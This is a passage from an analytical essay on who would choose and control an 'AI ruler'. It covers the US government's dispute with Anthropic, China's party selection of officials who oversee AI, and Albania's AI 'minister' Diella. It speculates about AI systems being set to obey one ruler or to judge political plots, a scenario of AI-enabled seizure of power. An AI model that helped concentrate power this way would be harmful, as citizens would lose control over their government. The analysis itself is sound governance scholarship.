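The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might invent new limits. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that doesn't trust a supplier can stop buying from it.

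On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute gave the department enough reason to consider it unreliable. The majority also rejected the claims about free speech and fair process.

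Much of the disagreement was about two verbs in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read neither verb as implying bad intent. The majority took "manipulate" to mean control skilfully and "deny" to mean decline to allow, so a supplier's actions can make it a risk whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant hidden sabotage by "nefarious actors". She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the department thinks unreasonable is certain to qualify as a risk.

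The judges' politics don't fully explain the result. Joe Biden appointed Lin (Fortune, 2026), and Trump appointed the two judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. But Henderson, whom the Republican president George H.W. Bush appointed (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing. The two courts were also interpreting different laws, although they gave opposite answers to the same question about free speech.

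Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Clearinghouse's summary of the California case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, lists the government's appeal against Lin's temporary March order as still open in October. For now, her ruling protects Anthropic from the ban on its dealings with contractors and from the order to civilian agencies, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep the company out of sensitive systems. BBC News reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

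### Early access, export controls and the Accord

The administration was also gaining influence over what AI companies could sell to the public. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict what companies may provide to foreigners, so they can amount to a ban on an online service with customers around the world. The models were back on sale on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as licensing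 in practice. Companies may be free on paper to refuse early access, but they now know that the government can take a model off the market.

A licensing law would probably give companies more protection than the current arrangement. It would normally state which tests a model has to pass, how long officials have to decide and where a company can appeal. Officials can now threaten export controls without publishing a standard or giving a reason. That may be defensible in an emergency, since officials who learn of a dangerous capability can't wait two years for Congress. But it also leaves a lot of room for favouritism, and outsiders can't tell whether there has been any.

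On 29 September AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to Reuters, the White House said in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anthropic made this commitment while the Pentagon officially classed it as a risk. Minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

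The accord could become a useful check on lab heads if the auditors are independent and report to someone who can act. But the companies choose and presumably pay their auditors, and must hire them a month before the standards are due.

### Who could challenge these decisions

| Decision | Who made it | Who could challenge it | What the public could learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sacks's ethics waivers | The White House | In practice only the Justice Department, which answers to the president | The waivers, but not the value of all his remaining holdings |
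| Supply-chain designation | The defense secretary | Anthropic, in two courts | Most of the reasoning, but only after Anthropic sued |
| Withdrawal of two models | The Commerce Department | Anthropic, mainly on constitutional grounds | That it happened, and how long it lasted |
| Early access to models | The White House, with the companies' agreement | Almost nobody while it stays voluntary | Very little |
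| White House Accord | The president and the companies | Nobody can sue to make a company keep a voluntary promise | The main commitments and deadlines |

The designation was the easiest of these to challenge, partly because it rested on laws with definitions and procedures, and Anthropic could point to each step that Hegseth had missed. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review agencies, so several of the arguments that won in San Francisco would not have been available against the June withdrawal. A voluntary arrangement is even harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to it has no decision to appeal.

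The government has disclosed more about the designation than about the framework for testing models. It had to file its reasons for the designation in court, along with months of emails between Michael and Amodei. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders can't judge whether officials are acting out of caution or favouring their friends without knowing which models the officials have seen, what they asked for and which companies objected.

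### Security, party, duty or ambition

Ambition for control is one possible explanation for the treatment of Anthropic, and there are at least three others. One is concern for security. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" rule into all the Pentagon's AI contracts in January, so he hadn't written it for one company. The United States went to war with Iran the day after the deadline, and the Pentagon had good reason to want tools that would work without a supplier's permission. But the Pentagon had praised Claude for two years under the same or tighter limits, and it planned to keep using Claude for months after calling it a risk. By April, other parts of the government were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new model, Mythos. Officials who expected sabotage would probably not have done these things.

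Party politics also played a part. Trump's post was openly partisan, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that Amodei urged people he knew to vote against Trump in 2024 and that officials close to Sacks looked into whether Claude was "woke". But a purely partisan government would probably not have kept negotiating with Anthropic or invited it into the accord.

Legal duty explains more of the administration's behavior than its critics usually acknowledge. Under the Constitution the president commands the armed forces, and a defense secretary who let a private company decide which lawful orders to carry out would arguably be failing at his job. This makes ambition unusually hard to detect in officials. An official may insist on deciding everything because the law makes him responsible, whereas a founder who does so has chosen to. Duty explains the decision to drop Anthropic, but not the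 ban on contractors' dealings with the company, which the government's own lawyers couldn't defend.

That ban is the best evidence that someone wanted more than a reliable supplier. The department could have let the contract lapse, and Anthropic had offered to help. The ban did nothing to improve the Pentagon's software, but it showed other AI companies what could happen to them if they refused. It is consistent with either a wish to establish that the government decides or anger at a company that had argued in public. Lin's finding of retaliation points more toward anger, but the D.C. Circuit didn't accept that finding. None of this shows that Hegseth wanted control of AI for himself, and he will lose his authority over military AI when he leaves office.

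An official's motive matters less to the outcome here than a founder's does. The two disputed uses, mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human control, would both help a government rule without its citizens' consent. If officials remove limits on such uses for honest reasons, their successors still inherit an AI without those limits. Amodei's proposal in November to let the government block dangerous training runs has a similar weakness. It would give a strong new power over AI companies to whoever holds these posts next, including some who might use it in ways Amodei already knows about.

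### What the courts, Congress, voters and press did

The courts were the most effective check. Lin stopped most of the measures within a month, and agencies obeyed her. The Pentagon still removed Claude, and Anthropic's legal position remained unsettled more than eight months after Hegseth's post. A smaller company might not have survived the wait or been able to pay for two cases at once.

Congress did much less. The law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. He sent six identical letters that left this out, and Lin noted in the order that Congress didn't ask for more. Democratic senators wrote to Sacks about his waivers and how many days he had worked, but a minority party can't issue subpoenas on its own. Congress could also change the rules on export controls and early access by passing a law, over the president's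 veto if necessary, because those rules depend on powers it gave the president or never limited.

Elections are a slow and imprecise check on decisions like these. Voters can't remove Hegseth or an adviser directly, and Trump can't run for president again, so voters can punish only his party. They had a chance to do that in the November 2026 midterms, but a vote for Congress reflects opinions on the economy, the war and other issues as well as AI.

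The press reported what it could find about Sacks's finances, and he kept a role. Reporting also kept the Anthropic dispute in public view before the lawsuits forced the government to produce its records. But speaking to reporters has become riskier for companies. Michael's memo cited Amodei's public statements as a reason not to trust Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit let the designation stand.

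## China, where the party picks the officials who oversee AI

In China the Communist Party appoints the officials who make AI policy, and Xi Jinping, its general secretary, has more say over the top posts than anyone else. Three party bodies stand above the government: the Central Committee, with nearly 400 members counting alternates, the Politburo, with about two dozen, and the Politburo Standing Committee, with seven. If China ever chose an AI ruler, the selectors would probably be the seven men on the Standing Committee and officials they had appointed. In the United States, by contrast, voters choose the president, and a company that objects to his officials' orders can take them to court.

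### Who decides on AI

The party set up its Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023 to make China less dependent on foreign technology. Its director is Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who ranks sixth on the Standing Committee, according to The Wire China. Ding also speaks to foreigners about AI on the leadership's behalf. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that in October he met a group of business executives and academics, chaired by Apple's Tim Cook, and welcomed their support for a new international AI organisation.

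Ministries do most of the daily work of overseeing AI. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, calls the Cyberspace Administration the regulator, because it has led the writing and enforcement of binding AI rules. The coordinator is the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, which had little to do with AI until ChatGPT appeared and the top leaders gave it the job. From 2017 to early 2020, the key agency was the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The party can therefore reassign a minister's lead role on AI, which leaves the minister in a much weaker position than a founder.

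Xi sets the direction himself. In April 2025 he gave a speech at a Politburo study session on AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, the analyst Paul Triolo explains that experts use such sessions to inform senior leaders, and Xi uses them to signal his views to an industry. On 3 June the industry ministry met to turn his "important instructions" into a plan, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reports that officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong provinces held special meetings for the same purpose.

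Xi has also talked about AI's dangers, telling officials in January 2026 that China must not let it "spiral out of control" (The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026)). That September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a system to control AI's risks (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)). So officials do argue for caution in public, though Chen was voicing a concern Xi had already raised.

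Outsiders know more about which bodies exist than about what happens inside them. The party didn't reveal that Ding led the commission until June 2024, 15 months after creating it. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*, took the news as a sign that Xi was delegating more power. A report from IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, instead treats the commission as part of Xi's "authoritarian command and control" of science. Both could be right, since a leader can safely delegate to someone he trusts. The party doesn't publish the Standing Committee's debates or say who could order a lab to hand over a model's weights. It is also unclear whether Xi worries that people might lose control or that the party might.

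### What company heads can decide

Chinese lab heads need the state's permission to operate, and they depend on it for other things too. According to the Jamestown Foundation, companies accept party oversight in return for privileged access to capital, contracts and state data. Lab heads have also seen that complaining can be risky. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded the payments company Ant Group, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later the authorities halted Ant's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history. Anthropic lost business after its dispute with the Pentagon, but it could sue, and it won in one of two courts.

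Private money and open publication give Chinese companies a little independence. The startup Zhipu AI listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and later that year Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in a state newspaper, calls Kimi K3 the world's largest open-source model. Anyone can download it, so neither Moonshot nor the party can take it back. But the release also lets the state run and retrain the model without asking Moonshot. The premise that lab heads and officials would choose an AI ruler therefore applies in China mostly to officials.

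### Why a ruler may prefer a less able deputy

A ruler needs deputies, but any of them might join a plot against him. Gehlbach, a political scientist who studies autocracy, credits the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first model of the resulting trade-off between loyalty and competence, published in 2011 as *Dictators and Their Viziers*. In their model, a competent deputy can tell how dangerous the ruler's enemies are, so he can also tell when he would gain by betraying the ruler.

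A simplified version works as follows. An enemy of the ruler invites the deputy to join a plot, which would succeed with probability q. A successful plot is worth 1 to the deputy, a failed one costs him 1, and staying loyal is worth 0. He can't be sure whether the plot is strong enough to succeed, but his judgement is right with probability r. If he thinks it is strong, he gains on average by joining only if

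qr > (1 − q)(1 − r).

The left side is the chance that the plot is strong and he sees it, and the right side is the chance that it is weak and he misjudges it. The condition simplifies to r > 1 − q.

Suppose three plots in ten would succeed. A deputy who judges a plot's chances correctly 60% of the time should stay loyal even when a plot looks strong, because he is too likely to be wrong. One who is right 90% of the time will join the plots that look strong, and will bring down the ruler in 27% of cases. The ruler is therefore safe only with deputies who are right no more than 70% of the time, even though a better one would be more useful. Rulers in more danger have to accept worse advice, because the limit falls from 90% when one plot in ten would succeed to 60% when four in ten would.

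Zakharov (2016) gives another reason for the same preference in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*. Able subordinates have better prospects if the ruler falls, so they have less reason to protect him. Neither model can be used to measure how strong the effect is in China. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists who wrote the viziers paper calls its model a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

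Applied to officials trusted with powerful AI, the model predicts that an insecure ruler will choose people who are bad at judging when he is weak. They may still be good at overseeing AI, since a brilliant engineer with no feel for politics would suit such a ruler. But the AI could supply the political judgement the engineer lacks. If it assessed plots correctly 90% of the time and gave its honest opinion to whoever operated it, the engineer would become a threat to the ruler.

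A ruler who understood this might divide control of the system among several officials, or train it to report plots to him. He might also have it obey him alone, which in Hibbard's formula means putting all the weight on one person. He could do this out of fear, without any great wish to run everything.

### Who gets promoted

Researchers can't observe officials' loyalty, but they can see whom officials worked with and how their provinces did. In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) built a database of Central Committee members' careers to test the popular idea that the party promotes people whose provinces grow fast. The party reveals its members' ranks only in part, so the researchers used a statistical method for incomplete rankings. They found no evidence that fast growth earned a higher rank at any party congress since the economic reforms began. Factional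 ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected all mattered substantially.

Economic growth seems to help officials who have the right connections. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014), in *Political Selection in China*, studied provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009. They counted a leader as connected if he had once worked in the same branch of the party or government, at the same time, as a sitting member of the Standing Committee. On average, 7% of provincial leaders were promoted. A one-standard-deviation increase in growth raised the chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for unconnected ones. Leaders who performed poorly were unlikely to be promoted even if they had connections.

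Jia and colleagues suggest that top leaders gain from an able colleague only while they themselves remain in power. If being in office is worth R, a colleague's ability a adds ηa, and they survive with probability p, then promoting that colleague is worth

p(R + ηa).

Officials with personal ties to a ruler are less likely to betray that ruler, so p, the probability that they stay loyal, is higher and their ability is worth more. If ties raised p from 80% to 95%, for instance, the same ability would be worth about 19% more. Rulers could then appoint capable people with less of the risk that Egorov and Sonin describe.

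Two results favour loyalty as the explanation for this advantage. First, the advantage didn't shrink as a provincial leader's record got longer. It should have shrunk if the explanation were the more innocent one, that top leaders talk more often to people they know and so can better tell whether a province's growth is its leader's doing. Second, the advantage was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron, and so more likely to be a follower than a rival.

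*Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) compared party secretaries and government heads of provinces, prefectures and counties appointed between 1999 and 2007, and found that economic results mattered more for promotion at the lower levels. A county official is no threat to the Standing Committee, so the party can safely reward him for doing his job well. But findings on political selection vary a great deal, according to the review *Political Selection in China* (Manion, 2023), and none of these studies measures ambition for control.

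Most of the data also predate Xi's dominance. The best evidence on his time in power is a study by Ruixue Jia and Yiqing Xu of 1,598 Central Committee members between 1982 and 2017, summarised in *Experience vs. Connections*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI. Over most of that period, members who moved often between local government, central government, the party apparatus and the army had a 9.1 percentage point higher chance of entering the Politburo than those who stayed in one of these, more than double the baseline. That advantage disappeared at the 2017 congress, while ties to Xi became much more valuable.

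Ding's career fits this pattern. He started at a materials research institute in Shanghai and came to direct it. In 2007 he worked directly under Xi, then the city's party secretary, and from 2017 to 2023 he ran the party office that manages the leader's business. He has never governed a province. One appointment proves little, but Ding was an obvious choice if Xi wanted someone technically literate and personally close to him.

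### Purges among Xi's own appointees

Personal ties have not protected senior officials. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers, among them He Weidong, a Politburo member and a vice chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces, whom Xi had promoted unusually fast. It accused the nine of serious breaches of discipline and of crimes involving very large sums of money. In January 2026 the ministry announced that Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice chairman, was under investigation for suspected serious violations. Xi had kept Zhang on past the customary retirement age. The public has not heard either man's side.

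Meyer, Shih and Lee (2016), in *Factions of Different Stripes*, treat an earlier round of purges as strong evidence that factions still organised the party elite. The recent cases are harder to explain as one faction defeating another, because observers had counted He among Xi's own people. Outsiders can't tell whether he was corrupt, Xi came to doubt his loyalty, or rivals turned Xi against him. His colleagues have learned that a history with Xi isn't enough to keep them safe, and most will probably respond by following Xi's stated wishes more closely.

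### Obedient officials and an ambitious leader

In the frontier labs, the worry was that founders reach the top because they want to be in charge. In the Chinese system, showing that wish is dangerous for anyone below the very top, so the party's selection process may favour people who don't have it. It also lets through people who hide it well. Either kind of official is likely to pass the leader's aims on to an AI without questioning them. The conclusion that an AI ruler would serve its selectors can therefore hold even if nearly all the officials involved don't want control, as long as the leader does and nobody objects.

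Promoting officials for obedience could make it much less likely that anyone objects to a bad aim for an AI ruler. Suppose seven people must approve the ruler's aims. If each has a 30% chance of objecting to a bad aim, the chance that at least one objects is 92%. If promotion has favoured obedience so strongly that each has only a 3% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects falls to 19%.

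During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated their harvests because Mao Zedong expected enormous ones. The state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Officials who knew that the leader had personally backed an AI ruler would have a similar reason to report that it was working well.

The meetings that followed Xi's speech in 2025 are much weaker evidence of unthinking obedience. Ministries everywhere carry out their leaders' policies, and American agencies stopped using Claude when Trump told them to. Knowing whether any Chinese official had returned an instruction on AI with objections would be more informative, but the party would be unlikely to publish that.

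### Long careers, colleagues and elections

Defenders of the party's system can point out that the party observes officials for decades before giving them much power. By the time an official reaches the Politburo, several superiors have watched him run things and deal with failure. A lab founder can gain comparable influence over AI within a few years, and his investors may know him only from pitch meetings. Long observation should screen out the lazy and the reckless. It is less reliable at detecting ambition, because the observers are mostly superiors, and an ambitious official has every reason to behave modestly in front of them.

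Colleagues have also restrained leaders at times. In 1962, after the famine, Mao criticised himself before thousands of officials, and Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping took charge of repairing the economy. The Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Jia and colleagues note the common belief that the Standing Committee decides by consensus, which would give each member some power to delay decisions. But Mao regained his authority and purged Liu in the Cultural Revolution. In 1989 the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed martial law in Beijing, and Deng, who no longer sat on the Standing Committee, overruled him and had him removed. Collective leadership seems to work while no one person dominates, and the growing value of ties to Xi suggests it is weaker now.

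Elections reward ambition too. Nobody becomes president of the United States without wanting the job badly, and in the Konstanz experiment the politicians who spent the most to win a nomination gave voters the least. Manion still concludes that the evidence favours elections as the way to get good government, while calling China a sophisticated and partly successful contrast. An electoral system can also remove a leader who would like to stay. Trump's term ends in January 2029 whether or not he wants to leave. China's constitution limited presidents to two terms until 2018, when the legislature abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to 2. The official reason was to bring the presidency into line with Xi's party and military posts, which have no term limit. The party congress due in 2027 could give him a fourth term as party leader.

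## Albania's AI minister and the officials who built it

In September 2025 Albania, a country of about 2.4 million people that hopes to join the European Union by 2030, gave an AI system the title of minister. Neither the United States nor China has given an AI system a post in government. Edi Rama, prime minister since 2013, was forming his fourth government in a row when he announced that an AI called Diella, Albanian for "sun", would oversee all public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods, services and building work. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

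Procurement is a good place to test the case for an AI ruler. The field is narrow, and most of its rules are already written down. Officials who award contracts also have many chances to take bribes or favor relatives, and a machine has no personal finances or family to benefit.

### What the decrees said

President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree on 12 September. Article 2 made him, as prime minister, responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence. The decree of 15 September that appointed the cabinet also contained a sentence about the virtual minister. Neither decree gave the virtual minister, called Diella, any powers of its own.

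Rama had said that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella. The agency that runs Diella answers to the prime minister, so a full transfer would have moved control over contracts from many ministries to a system under him. That might have reduced corruption, since fewer officials could have sold contracts. But such a transfer can also increase a leader's power while he appears to be giving it to a machine.

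### From chatbot to cabinet

The agency is the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which manages e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. AKSHI launched Diella there as a chatbot in January 2025. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that AKSHI built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. If Diella still uses an OpenAI model, the California company has more influence over its answers than most of the Albanian cabinet does.

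Diella's documented work is mostly that of a chatbot. The government said it had helped issue 36,600 digital documents by the time it was promoted. As a minister it has mainly made appearances. When Rama presented it to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Jakes reported in the *New York Times* that the avatar has also spoken at international conferences. The actor Anila Bisha sued the government in 2026, alleging that it had used her face and voice for the minister without permission. The government denies misusing her likeness.

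The government says that people will be able to audit Diella's decisions. But in August 2026, almost a year after the announcement, IntelliNews reported that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. On 17 November the government launched a new model of centralised procurement, which the avatar introduced in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*. *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports Rama's promises of lower costs and less bureaucracy. According to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike*, he declared that everything passes through Diella. He also announced a second virtual assistant, called Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

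These were promises made at a launch, and no published figures show that procurement has become cleaner or cheaper. Useful figures would include the share of tenders with only one bidder, the gap between winning bids and the state's price ceilings, and the number of successful complaints by losing firms. If some ministries join the new system before others, researchers could compare the two groups.

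Rama promised that Diella would be in charge of every public tender, but more than a year later there is no public record of it deciding any.

### The challenge in the Constitutional Court

Sali Berisha, who leads the opposition Democratic Party, immediately accused the president of seriously violating the constitution and said the party would go to court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. Thirty-nine members of parliament brought the case. They argued that the decrees had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or any law. They said this also bypassed the constitutional safeguards for appointing ministers.

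The Constitutional Court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the court's announcement, which considers three ways in which the judges might have reviewed the decrees:

1. The court can review general rules that state bodies make. But the disputed sentences had a legal effect only on the prime minister, so they weren't general rules.
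2. It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers. But the 39 members were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one.
3. It can decide whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. But in this case there was no such office-holder, whatever word the decrees used.

The court published its full reasons a month later. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges described Diella as a computer program without legal capacity, which officials use to process data in tenders, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it. They also said it isn't a ministry, because it has no staff structure, property or legal liability. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

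Rama won the case because the court found that Albania legally has no AI minister, which contradicted his announcement. The court also held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, which would seriously obstruct any attempt to give Diella real authority by decree. Rama had called Diella an AI "instrument" at the United Nations two weeks earlier, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

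The ruling went against the opposition partly because Diella's office did not legally exist. The same reasoning would apply if officials began to follow Diella's recommendations without checking them. Diella would then have great influence over contracts, but the rules on ministers' eligibility and outside interests still wouldn't cover it. A firm that lost a tender would have to challenge the officials who signed the decision, and might never learn how much they had relied on the software.

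Albania's other rules on AI were weak when Diella took up its title. The Albanian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, reviewed the country's AI rules with the research centre SCiDEV (KShH 2025) and found technical guidance without clear legal duties, oversight or any requirement to assess the effect on human rights. The state's methodology for using AI was not binding, and the national AI strategy was still a draft.

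### The charges against AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025 an investigation by SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, led to restrictions on eight people. They included AKSHI's director general, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, who were both put under house arrest. SPAK suspects them of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders, Tirana Times reported. Prosecutors accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of leading the group.

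Both men avoided arrest at first, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*. French police caught Beqiraj on 24 July 2026, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station. Albanian police arrested Agasi in Durrës on 26 August.

Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) gives the fullest account of the allegations. SPAK has investigated 19 of AKSHI's procurement procedures, worth up to 5.9 billion lek (about €59 million). Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated the value of tenders and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw complaints. They suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen tenders. IntelliNews adds that officials allegedly took kickbacks, some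 as cash hidden in wine boxes. Citing the case file, Tirana Times also reports that prosecutors suspect a company called EA Solution was set up to pass a contractor's money to Agasi.

No court has decided whether any of these allegations is true. Tirana Times (2025) wrote that the investigation had "revealed the existence" of a criminal group inside AKSHI's leadership, but prosecutors still have to prove that the group existed. By August 2026 SPAK had charged Karçanaj, Delibashi and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted anyone. A court had approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, and an appeals court later overturned part of what SPAK had requested.

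Karçanaj's lawyers challenged her house arrest, and the High Court replaced it with milder restrictions. She has to report to the judicial police twice a month and may not leave the country. The court was deciding how to supervise a suspect, so its ruling is little evidence of whether she is guilty. She was still under investigation on 3 November, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*, which quotes no response from her to the allegations. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reported in October that the investigation had reached Agasi's links with a former head of the state intelligence service, who is also under house arrest.

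Asked about the case, Rama said "we have to wait and see", according to Koha. The reported charges don't include him, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. There is no public evidence that anyone altered Diella to favour a bidder, and it had so little authority over tenders that altering it would hardly have been worthwhile.

### What an honest machine could have stopped

If the allegations are true, having Diella evaluate AKSHI's bids with perfect honesty from the start would have made less difference than Rama's promise implies, because most of the alleged methods don't involve bribing the person who compares the bids.

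| Alleged method | Could an incorruptible evaluator stop it? |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the winner in advance | Only if officials couldn't write the requirements to suit one firm |
| Inflating the tender's value | Perhaps, by comparing it with prices for similar purchases |
| Threatening competitors | No, because it would see only that a firm had withdrawn |
| Paying kickbacks through false invoices | No, because the money moves after the award |

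Suppose a contract has a price ceiling of €1 million, and an honest firm would bid €700,000 and a favoured firm €950,000. An honest evaluator picks the cheaper bid and saves the state €250,000. But if someone scares the honest firm away, the same evaluator receives only one valid bid and correctly awards the contract for €950,000. An auditor who checked only the evaluator's decision would find nothing wrong. Using an honest AI evaluator could even make a rigged tender look more respectable.

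Some of AKSHI's contracts were also state secrets, and a system run by AKSHI would have access to them only if the agency's leaders allowed it. AI could still search thousands of contracts for firms that repeatedly won at prices close to the ceiling, and it might find leads that human auditors had missed. But the leads would have to go to someone outside the agency under suspicion.

SPAK's prosecutors don't owe their jobs to Rama. They can search homes, question witnesses and ask courts to seize money, none of which Diella was designed to do. In recent years SPAK has arrested a former president, Ilir Meta, and the mayor of Tirana, Erion Veliaj, who belongs to Rama's party. Both men deny wrongdoing.

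### Who had an interest in Diella

The case fits the first two premises of the argument well. A prime minister chose the AI, officials built it, and a frontier lab supplied some of the technology. The case is less helpful on the premise about filters. AKSHI already ran e-Albania and its chatbot, so the job went to the officials who happened to be in charge there, without a contest to find the best people to build an honest procurement system.

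If the charges are proved, those officials were very badly suited to the task because of greed rather than ambition for control. That would fit the pattern in the Indian dice experiments, and AKSHI's secret contracts would have made theft harder to detect. Any country that asks its existing technology agency to build an AI ruler would take on that agency's problems.

Rama's motives are harder to judge. Every prime minister has an interest in how the state awards contracts, because contracts can reward supporters and scandals can end careers. Rama also had a legitimate reason to want cleaner tenders, since the European Union expects Albania to reduce corruption before it joins. A virtual minister was also an easy way to get publicity. In October 2025 he joked that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, AI assistants for the members of parliament from his own party, so he may not have taken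 the title entirely seriously. He could show that he meant to limit his own influence by publishing Diella's instructions and handing control of the system to a body he can't direct.

The outside check worked better against the officials than against the project. Prosecutors have charged AKSHI's former leaders, but the decrees remain in force and Rama is expanding Diella's role. Investigating the officials was also easier in one respect than it might be under an AI ruler. They ran a chatbot with almost no power, and SPAK could question witnesses and freeze bank accounts without going through it. AKSHI also runs government systems that process sensitive information. If an AI ruler managed the state's records and payments, prosecutors might have to get their evidence from the people they suspected.

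## Whether institutions can offset ambition

Albania's prosecutors could act against AKSHI's leaders without anyone having first picked honest officials. People have defended institutions for centuries because they don't depend on officials being honest. If good rules can make selfish people behave well, adverse selection among the people who would choose an AI ruler does much less harm, and the argument's fifth premise, that no institutional check will stop them, is false.

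### Government for knaves

In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the philosopher David Hume endorses an old maxim that anyone designing a government should assume every man is a knave, someone who acts only from private interest. Otherwise people's liberty depends on the goodwill of their rulers, which Hume considers no security at all. He doesn't believe that everyone is a knave, and he finds it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but "false in fact". He explains this by arguing that people behave worse in groups. A man who would be ashamed to cheat for himself will cheat for his party, because his own side will approve. And since an assembly decides by majority, a self-interested majority makes the whole body act as if it had no honest members.

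The remark about parties applies to founders whom a test of personal ambition would miss. A founder who wants nothing for himself may still go to great lengths to make sure the lab he considers responsible beats the one he considers reckless.

James Madison used a similar idea in *The Federalist 51* (1788) to defend the proposed US constitution. Each branch of government should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches, and shouldn't depend on those branches for their pay. Officeholders also need the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. A senator who wants to be important will defend the Senate's powers, and the public benefits whether or not the senator cares about it.

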